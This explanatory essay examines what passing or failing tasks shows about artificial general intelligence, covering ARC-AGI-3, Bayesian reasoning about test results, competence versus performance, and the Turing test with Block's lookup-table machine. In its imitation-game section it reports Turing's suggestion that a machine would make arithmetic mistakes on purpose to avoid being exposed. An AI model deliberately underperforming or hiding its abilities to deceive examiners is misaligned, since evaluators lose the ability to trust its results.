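# Necessary and Sufficient Tests for Artificial General Intelligence: What Passing or Failing a Task Shows

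## What makes a task a necessary or a sufficient test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability. People disagree about whether that requires doing every intellectual task a human can do, doing most of them, or being able to learn any of them. Most past AI programs were narrow. A chess program, for example, only plays chess. Researchers can't measure a machine's generality directly, so they give it tasks and argue about what the results show.

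Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term AGI became popular partly as a reaction against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt their colleagues were putting too much effort into single tasks such as games and had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

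A common view is that failing such a task shows a machine is not an AGI, but passing doesn't show that it is one. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer at the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, takes this view of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games that the foundation built to test for general intelligence. In Push to Talk's spring 2026 article *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Donkers says that if ARC-AGI-3 "gets saturated", meaning that systems score close to the maximum, "it doesn't mean we have AGI." But while the games remain unsolved, Donkers adds, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI."

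### Two arguments that look alike

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never happens without it. Knowing how the knight moves is necessary for playing chess well, but it is not enough, since plenty of people know this and still play badly. A condition is sufficient if the thing always follows from it. Checkmating the opponent is sufficient for winning a game, but not necessary, because opponents also resign or run out of time.

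Chess is a necessary test for AGI if every AGI would pass it, and a sufficient test if only an AGI could pass it. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who says "good chess requires general intelligence" is calling chess a *sufficient* test, because if only general intelligence can produce good chess, then good chess proves general intelligence. Someone who calls chess a necessary test is claiming that anything with general intelligence can play chess.

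Suppose that chess is a necessary test. Here are two arguments that start from that premise:

| | From a failure | From a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Every AGI can play chess. | Every AGI can play chess. |
| Premise | This system cannot play chess. | This system can play chess. |
| Conclusion | This system is not an AGI. | This system is an AGI. |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Yes | No |

The argument from a failure, a form called *modus tollens*, is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The argument from a pass commits a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Its first premise is that every AGI can play chess, but things that are not AGIs may be able to play chess too. Similarly, every grandmaster knows the rules of chess, but a seven-year-old at a chess club can know them without being a grandmaster.

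Changing the first premise to "*only* an AGI can play chess" makes the argument from a pass valid, but Deep Blue, a narrow machine that plays well, shows that the new premise is false. Nobody can refute the original premise, that every AGI can play chess, in the same way, because that would take an AGI that cannot play, and there is no undisputed AGI to examine. The closest substitute is a person. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on the foundation's tests, calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence", and a great many people cannot play chess. A single narrow machine can therefore refute the claim that a test is sufficient, but whether a test is necessary depends mostly on what one means by AGI.

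### What a correct answer leaves open

The fallacy is central to the argument against benchmarks in Roitblat's *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). Benchmarks are fixed collections of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Roitblat distinguishes whether a system produces correct answers from whether it uses general intelligence to produce them. A benchmark score measures only correctness. Roitblat compares this to finding an empty cookie jar, which isn't enough to tell who took the cookies. Similarly, a student who passes an exam may have known the subject or the answer key.

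Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. The programs that later won did so by searching a tree. Each position branches into all the positions that one legal move can reach, and the program searches these branches for the move with the best prospects. According to Roitblat, people had already done the hard part when they saw that chess could be represented as a tree. Chess also suits this method unusually well because it has a known starting position, a fixed set of legal moves and a definite rule for who has won. Few problems outside games have all three, so success at chess gives little reason to expect success at running a school or settling a quarrel.

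Roitblat is right that passing a test doesn't by itself prove anything about how the machine did it, but also claims that correct answers on benchmarks have no value for inferring general intelligence. That doesn't follow, because people often infer a cause from an effect by ruling out other causes. If many capable engineers looked for a narrow method of passing a test and found none, a pass would be evidence of general intelligence, though not proof.

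The argument also assumes that whether a machine counts as AGI depends on how it works, which not everyone accepts. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels that deliberately considers what a system can do and not how it does it, as lead author Meredith Ringel Morris told Scientific American. On their approach, Deep Blue falls short because it could only play chess, not because it used tree search.

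### Tasks with a reputation for being sufficient

Researchers call a task "AI-complete", or sometimes "AI-hard", if they believe only an AGI could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical study of how hard problems are for computers. NP is a family of problems whose solutions are quick to check. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all.

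In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a definition close to this model. Under his definition, a problem is AI-complete if humans can solve it and an efficient procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. Such a task would be a sufficient test, because a system that solved it could use the conversions to solve every other AI problem.

The analogy with NP-completeness does not extend to proof. Mathematicians have proved the conversions for thousands of NP-complete problems, but nobody has done so for understanding a story or recognizing what is in a photograph, because those tasks have no formal statement. Calling a task "AI-complete" therefore expresses a belief, and such beliefs have a poor record. People once put machine translation on the list, but programs that only translate now do it well enough for everyday use. Hofstadter held the same kind of belief about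 chess.

### One counterexample against any number of passes

The difference between failing and passing becomes clearer when the definition of AGI takes the form of a statement about a set of tasks. Let T be the set of tasks that matter, and let s be some system. Then

AGI(s) ⇔ for every task t in T, s can do t.

A system s is not an AGI if and only if there is at least one task in T that it cannot do. Every task in T is therefore a necessary test. If chess is in T, for example, a system that cannot play chess is not an AGI, however well it writes, translates or proves theorems.

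Passing many tests does not prove that a system is an AGI. A system that has passed tests in chess, Go, translation and 997 other tasks might be one, but a system that can do only those thousand tasks would get the same results without being an AGI. If T were short, a tester could prove that a system is an AGI by testing every task in it. For example, if AGI were defined as skill at ten named board games, the testing could be done in a week. But the intellectual tasks that people do have no final list, because people keep inventing new games, trades and branches of mathematics. Any finite set of passes therefore leaves an unlimited number of tasks untested.

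The philosopher Karl Popper made the same point about scientific laws. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) gives the example that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. "This system can do every task in T" has the form of a universal law, with tasks in place of swans.

In the interview with Push to Talk, Gregory Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, borrows Popper's vocabulary to say that the foundation makes a falsifiable claim: humans can solve its games and AI cannot, so there is no AGI yet. Leading models scored below 1 percent in March 2026, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) cited strong performances on the public games by models with a harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations,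 keeps its notes and passes on its actions. If some system solved the hidden games too, the premise that AI cannot solve them would be false and Kamradt's argument would fail, but his conclusion that there is no AGI yet could still be true. Donkers accepts this, saying that a saturated benchmark would not mean AGI.

A tester who cannot examine all of T can still keep secret which part the exam will cover. *General intelligence test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests judging a machine by whether it avoids behaving stupidly in an environment that is new to it, with the examiner free to choose anything. An engineer who knows that the exam will be chess can write a chess program, but otherwise has to prepare the machine for whatever might come. The exam is still finite, so passing it proves nothing in the strict sense, but secrecy removes the easiest way to get a false pass, which is a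 pass by a system without the general ability being tested. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) takes a similar position on a published set of twelve requirements. Failing one rules out AGI, while passing all twelve does not prove it and is meaningful only if the builders did not know the tests.

Even the valid argument depends on the premise that the system cannot do the task, which a tester has to infer. The tester observes only that the system did not play chess well on a particular day, with the board described in a certain notation and a certain time limit. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A grandmaster with a high fever may lose to a club player without having lost the ability to play. When a system has an ability that the manner of testing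 hides, the result is a false failure, and the valid argument can then lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. Similarly, before scientists let a black swan overturn the law that all swans are white, they should check that it isn't a white swan covered in soot.

Passing a test also doesn't prove that a system has the ability being tested. The claim that a system can play chess covers an enormous number of positions, and ten won games sample very few of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly treats success on particular datasets as usually necessary but not sufficient for solving the task they illustrate.

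### How the definition changes the verdict

So far, T has stood for whichever tasks matter, and an AGI has had to pass every one of them. Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks belong in T and how many a system must pass, and these choices change what losing a chess game shows about whether a system is an AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definition to judge the claim that current AI systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be accepted under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a scale of capability levels, the psychology of human abilities, or the efficiency of learning. The economic definition gave no verdict because data were lacking on whether AI was replacing labor. The individual verdicts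 deserve little weight, since one person chose and scored all the definitions and AI has advanced a lot since 2025. The disagreement among them matters more because it arose from overlapping evidence. Aguilera Briones remarks that three prominent definitions describe three different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

**All human tasks.** The saying about chess seems to presuppose this definition, but Aguilera Briones points out that phrases of this type hide a choice of which humans, which tasks and what conditions. If T holds everything that *some* human can do, it includes grandmaster chess, and a machine that falls short of grandmaster strength is not an AGI. No human would qualify either, since no one person can play grandmaster chess, perform heart surgery and write good poems in Finnish. If T holds only what nearly every adult can do, chess drops out,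 because so many adults never learned it. Readers of *General intelligence test* commented that people also do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, so a standard that forbids all stupidity excludes humans, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. Dropping the reference to humans makes the problem worse. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, notes that "any problem whatever" includes problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop.

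**Most tasks.** Here a single failure refutes nothing. To say what "most" means, one has to give each task a weight, for instance by how often it comes up, and then require that

P(s can do t) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task t drawn at random according to those weights.

If δ is 0.1, a system may fail tasks that make up a tenth of the total weight. If chess makes up a thousandth, a system that cannot play chess may still qualify, and a critic would have to find failures that together make up more than a tenth of the weight. Passes become more useful as evidence. A system that fails 1 percent of tasks would pass 300 randomly drawn tasks only about 5 percent of the time, so passing all 300 is decent evidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. This works only if the tasks are drawn at random, which benchmark tasks seldom are.

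Someone has to choose the weights, and Majumdar stresses that the same system can satisfy a definition of this form under one distribution of tasks and fail it under another. In the extreme case where chess gets all the weight, Deep Blue satisfies the definition. Scientific American observes that DeepMind's proposed levels do not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master to count as general.

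**Most economically valuable work.** OpenAI's charter counts systems as AGI if they are "highly autonomous" and do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but offered no new definition. Under the charter, T is the set of economically valuable tasks, and a system must outperform humans at most of them. Chess hardly belongs to T, since very few people earn a living by playing it. A machine could therefore do most of the world's paid work and count as an AGI under the charter, yet play chess badly. The system as a whole must also be "highly autonomous", so a machine that needed a person to direct each step would fail the definition, whatever its results.

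*ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Because the definition says "any", a single failure can show that a system is not an AGI, but it has to be a failure to learn. If a system new to chess loses its first game, that doesn't count against it, since a human newcomer would lose too. If it still can't play after the lessons and practice that would make a person a passable beginner, it is not an AGI under this definition.

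Strong play no longer counts as a pass if the machine needed millions of practice games to achieve it. ARC Prize argues that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill at a chosen task, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. It therefore rejects the economic definition of AGI as a measure of intelligence, though it calls it a useful goal.

A fair comparison of learning speed has to account for what each learner already knew, so chess is a poor test. An adult who learns chess in a month draws on decades of other experience. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its training data usually includes more writing about chess than any grandmaster has read. To measure how quickly a model learns a game from the beginning, testers have to invent a new game.

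## How much one result should change one's mind

To prove from a failure at chess that a system is not an AGI, a tester must be certain that every AGI can play chess and that this system cannot. In practice, the tester is only fairly sure of either. With probability theory, the tester can still use these uncertain premises to calculate how much a win or a loss should change their confidence that the system is an AGI.

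The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let P(AGI) be the probability, before the test, that the system is an AGI. This is called the prior. Let P(AGI | pass) be the probability after the system has passed. Then

P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) / [P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(pass | not AGI) × P(not AGI)].

The bottom of the fraction is the overall chance of a pass, whether it comes from an AGI or from anything else. The rule is easier to use with odds:

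odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | AGI) / P(pass | not AGI).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the result is if the system is an AGI than if it is not. The same holds for a failure, with "fail" in place of "pass" throughout.

### A chess test with invented numbers

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are AGIs, so the prior probability that any one of them is an AGI is 10 percent. If 95 percent of the AGIs and 5 percent of the other systems pass a certain chess test, then 95 AGIs and 45 other systems pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a system is an AGI from 10 percent to 95 out of 140, or about 68 percent.

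Now suppose that specialized chess engines have become common, and 90 percent of the systems that are not AGIs pass. These systems account for 810 of the 905 passes and AGIs for the other 95, so a system that passes has a 10.5 percent chance of being an AGI. A pass is now weak evidence of AGI because most other systems pass too, even though the AGIs play as well as before.

The same calculation applies to failures. If 95 percent of the other systems fail, 855 of them fail alongside 5 AGIs, and the probability that a failing system is an AGI drops to 0.6 percent. But if poor testing makes 40 percent of AGIs fail, 40 of the 895 failures are AGIs, and the probability drops only to 4.5 percent.

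| Result | AGIs with this result | Other systems with this result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, before chess engines | 95% | 5% | 19 | 68% |
| Pass, once engines are common | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Failure, good testing | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Failure, poor testing | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 4.5% |

Chess engines weaken the evidence from a failure too. If only 10 percent of non-AGI systems fail, a failure under good testing lowers the probability that a system is an AGI to about 5 percent instead of 0.6 percent, because failing is no longer typical of non-AGI systems.

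The pass rate for "other systems" depends on what the tester already knows. If the tester knows the system is a chess engine, the relevant comparison is with other chess engines, which nearly always pass, so the likelihood ratio for Deep Blue's win is close to one. If nobody built or trained the system for chess, the comparison excludes chess engines, and a pass is much stronger evidence of general intelligence.

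The common view that failing a task rules out AGI while passing proves nothing combines two extreme cases. Failing rules out AGI only if an AGI never fails the task. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then zero, so a failure reduces the probability that the system is an AGI to zero, whether it started at 10 percent or 99 percent. If "proves nothing" means that a pass is no evidence at all, the likelihood ratio of a pass must be one, which means other systems pass exactly as often as AGIs do.

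If every AGI would pass a test and some other systems fail it, passing is at least weak evidence of AGI. Passing would be no evidence only if other systems passed as often as AGIs do, which would mean that everything passes. Anyone who treats failure as strong evidence against AGI should therefore count a pass as some evidence for it, though perhaps very little.

### What a failure takes for granted

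The 40 percent in the example stands for AGIs that can play chess and fail anyway. To predict that an AGI will pass, a tester has to assume more than that it is an AGI. The system must have understood the task, the interface must have been fair, the scoring must have been right, and the system must have been trying. Written out in full, the argument is:

If the system is an AGI and the test was fair, the system passes. It did not pass, so either it is not an AGI or the test was unfair, or both.

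This inference is still valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the one people usually draw, because it leaves open whether the fault lies in the system, the test or both.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. A physicist always tests a group of hypotheses together, including assumptions about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem claimed only that a failed prediction leaves it unclear which hypothesis is wrong, whereas Quine held that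 one can keep any statement "come what may" by changing enough of one's other beliefs.

Each of the hidden premises can fail for ordinary reasons. A child may get a question about another person's beliefs wrong because the wording was confusing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive text as tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit of perception. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that scoring software may misread a model's answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis. An animal that recognizes itself in a mirror may still fail the standard test, which requires it to touch a mark on its body, because it doesn't care about the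 mark and so doesn't try.

How should someone divide the blame? Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from Strevens's *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). Let h be the main hypothesis, here that the system is an AGI, and let a be the auxiliary hypothesis that the test was fair. Suppose the failure d is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Then

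P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people both think there is a 60 percent chance that the test was fair, whether or not the system is an AGI. One is 90 percent sure that it is an AGI, and the other gives it 10 percent. After the failure, the believer drops to 78 percent and now thinks there is a 13 percent chance that the test was fair. The skeptic drops to about 4 percent and still thinks there is a 57 percent chance that it was fair. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, yet the same evidence leads the believer to blame the test and the skeptic to blame the machine. Gershman stresses that a strong prior can produce this kind of resistance without any wishful thinking. Arguing about a single failed test is therefore unlikely to settle a disagreement between people who began far apart.

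### Competence and performance

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because infants and animals can't explain why they failed. Their main tool is the distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it). Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected it.

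In one of Firestone's examples, babies drop their favorite toys with no sign of expecting them to fall. This could be because they know nothing about gravity, or because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in midair, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. So the babies did know something about gravity, and the original observation was a false failure.

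The other example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised Nim among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, so it was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

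Firestone proposes three ways of making comparisons "species-fair", and illustrates each with work on programs that classify images.

One way to compare a machine with people is to give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. The resulting pictures looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly tended to call them dogs.

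Researchers can also do the reverse and give people the machine's limitations. Image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "gray bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

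A fair comparison of people and machines sometimes needs different test materials for each. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Machine accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected using human results. This looked like a basic difference in how the two see, but when Funke and colleagues selected patches using machine results, machine accuracy collapsed in the same way.

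Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. Firestone considered explanations other than a real difference between people and machines, and rejected them all. People and machines chose between the same two answers, the pictures were plain, and blurry vision did not explain the result. On one problem people needed about six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that the difference was deep for networks of that design. Reaching that conclusion took a lot of work, and it doesn't automatically apply to machines built differently.

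In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a model's failure always shows a missing competence. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

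The phrasing of a question can matter just as much. A tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or check directly whether it assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Models often do better on the direct check, because the question also requires an explicit judgment about grammar. Hu and Frank, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), predicted that extra demands of this kind would hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children. If that holds generally, an awkward test is a more plausible explanation for a weak system's failure than for a strong one's, and a poor explanation for the failure of a supposed AGI.

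### When an excuse can be tested

An obvious objection is that someone who claims a system is an AGI can excuse every failure. If the system loses at chess, they can blame the wording of the prompt. If it loses again with a better prompt, they can blame the notation, and if it still loses when given a picture of the board, they can say it wasn't trying. No result could then count against the claim, which would make it of little use to anyone who wants to know what the system can do. Gershman describes the same worry among philosophers of science, who see such excuses as a slippery slope toward theories that nothing can refute.

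The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Quine that being able to keep a belief in the face of any evidence doesn't make it reasonable to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too quick, since Quine counted the rules of good reasoning among the beliefs that people can revise. A tester can mostly set that dispute aside, because many excuses imply predictions that can be tested. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that auxiliary hypotheses can gain or lose support through separate tests.

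Astronomy has two classic examples. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. They calculated where it should be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan turned out not to exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the oddity. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because each gave astronomers something to look for besides the error it was meant to explain.

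An excuse for a machine's failure is testable if it names a condition that someone can check or change and predicts the result. For example, someone can easily check whether the software cut off the last row of the board. Nobody can try every prompt, so "Some other prompt would have worked" becomes testable only once its defender writes the prompt down. If the excuse is that the wording was confusing, a tester can keep the logical form of the problem fixed and vary how it is presented, as *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

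Testing an excuse produces a new result that could count against the original claim again. In the chess example, a failure under poor testing left the probability of AGI at 4.5 percent. If the tester fixes the problem and repeats the test before engines are common, a pass would raise the probability to 47 percent and a second failure would lower it to about 0.2 percent, assuming the two results are independent once one knows whether the system is an AGI. That 0.2 percent is well below what the probability would have been if nobody had offered the excuse and testing had stopped after the first failure.

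A dispute from 2025 illustrates this. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to "reasoning models", language models trained to write out long working before they answer, and reported that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain complexity. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

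Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests for the models' failures. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat held only three people and there were six or more pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued, the models hit limits on how much they could write. Several models did very well when asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, although Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

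The excuse that some of the puzzles were impossible is mathematically correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it reliably handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. But it still struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, a shorter but much more tightly constrained puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that their models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. The excuse therefore accounts for the failures at six pairs and above, but not for those on smaller puzzles.

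The excuse about length held up less well. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, yet most models failed before nine, where the list of moves would take around 5,000 tokens. Lawsen answered that the models stopped early because they misjudged their limits or chose to be brief. One model provided some evidence for this by writing that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the excuse by asking for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. Over ten trials at each size, success still fell as the number of disks grew, and Gemini struggled at around eight. They concluded that length and limits in the model's reasoning each explained part of the original failures.

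Lawsen's request for a program also changed the task. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model might reproduce a program from its training data without being able to work through the puzzle. In general, making a test easier to take can reduce false failures but increase false passes, because a change that helps an able system show what it can do may also help a less able one pass. Roitblat gives the example of a study that compared doctors using a language model with the model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the standalone model, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. In Roitblat's view, the study really compared prompts, and the difference came from the cleverness of the people who wrote them.

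An explanation for a failure may support only a narrower claim than the one being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at puzzles such as "if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. A tester could check this with tasks that need counting but no analogy. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a statistical method for estimating several abilities at once from results on tasks with different demands.

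If the reply is right, the claim that those models could reason by analogy can stand. The claim that they were AGIs still fails, at least if an AGI must do everything that nearly every adult can do, because that includes counting. Under that definition, an excuse for a failure can defend a claim of AGI only if the fault lies outside the system's own intellectual abilities, as with an impossible puzzle or a scoring error. If the definition requires only most tasks, a defender can concede the failure at counting and argue about how much weight it deserves.

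## The Turing test in thought experiments and in trials

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought that if a machine passed his test, people would have good reason to say it could think, but that a machine might think and still fail. People who use chess as a test usually take the opposite view, treating a failure as decisive and a pass as weak evidence.

In Turing's earliest version of the test, from 1948, a weak chess player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a chess program that someone works through by hand, and tries to tell which it is. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the chess game with a conversation.

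### The imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's place. If interrogators chose wrongly as often as before, the machine would have done well. In the version most people now call the Turing test, a machine and a human each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

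Because everyone types, the machine doesn't need a human face or voice, but the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the next move in a chess position with two kings and a rook, and the contestant finds checkmate after 15 seconds. Another asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the contestant replies, "I never could write poetry." So no single task is compulsory, and a machine that couldn't play chess could say it had never learned, as many people truthfully would.

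Turing also includes the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The contestant takes about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

Arithmetic also explains why Turing didn't consider passing the test necessary for thinking. A man pretending to be a computer would soon give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to count as thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this a very strong objection, but replied that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine does pass.

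The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, concludes in an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that success in the imitation game is arguably sufficient for thinking but isn't necessary. Copeland compares it to spontaneous breathing, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive without it. Copeland also stresses that Turing offered a criterion for thinking rather than a definition, so it only has to work for machines that someone might actually build, not for every machine anyone can imagine.

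Turing was asking whether machines can think, and the term AGI came decades later. But a machine that could pass as human under questioning on any subject would need something close to the breadth of human ability, at least as far as typed text can show it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a complete dictionary of responses. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, contains the best-known version of this objection.

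Human judges may be too easy to fool, or they may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems "machinish". Block therefore removes the judge from the Turing test and proposes a stricter standard, under which a machine has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He then describes a machine that meets this standard without being intelligent.

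Suppose programmers write out every conversation that could fit into an hour-long test and in which the second speaker's replies make sense. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. The judge answers, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

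The machine always has a sensible reply because the programmers have prepared one for everything the judge could type. But Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because it only matches strings of characters and the programmers did all the thinking.

If Block is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. Whether behavior is intelligent would then depend on the processing that produces it, a view Block calls psychologism. This view allows a machine to be intelligent without processing information as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

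Not everyone accepts the conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the view that inner workings don't decide whether something has a mind. In Pelczar's version of the thought experiment, a computer running spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. For each pattern of sensory signals, it looks up the matching signals to send to the muscles, then moves on to the next sheet, so the body behaves just as before. On the view Pelczar defends, the person's beliefs survive the replacement.

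Whether the success of Block's machine would be evidence of AGI depends largely on how AGI is defined. Google DeepMind's scale considers only what a system can do, so how the machine finds its replies wouldn't matter. Roitblat asks whether general intelligence produced the answers, and by that standard the machine's success is a false pass.

The machine's one behavioral weakness is that it can't continue a conversation past an hour, whereas a person who can talk for an hour can usually talk for two. The programmers could fix this with a longer table, but they would have nowhere to store it.

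### How large the table would be

In the introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland replies that the lookup machine passes without thinking only in an imaginary world where computers can store and search an astronomically large table. He cites a 1952 discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman made a similar point about chess. Newman said that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that analyzed every possible variation of the game, but billions of years to get the result. Turing agreed that the time needed was the real technical difficulty.

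A rough calculation shows how quickly the table grows. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character of English text carries about one bit of information, once one takes into account how predictable English is. A message of 60 characters then has around 2⁶⁰ plausible versions, or about 10¹⁸. The machine needs a separate reply for every series of messages that the judge could have sent so far, so after n messages the number of entries is

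N(n) = (2⁶⁰)ⁿ = 2⁶⁰ⁿ.

| Messages from the judge | Entries needed for the next reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | about 10³⁶ |
| 4 | about 10⁷² |
| 5 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| 11 | about 10¹⁹⁹ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and by the fifth message the table needs more entries than that. This conclusion doesn't depend much on Shannon's estimate. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from each time, the number of entries would exceed the number of atoms by the 27th message.

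In 2007, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the test by pointing to how quickly the number of possible conversations grows with their length. Any real machine has limited storage, so one that keeps up a long conversation on any subject can't have all its replies written down in advance and must have a more compact way of producing them.

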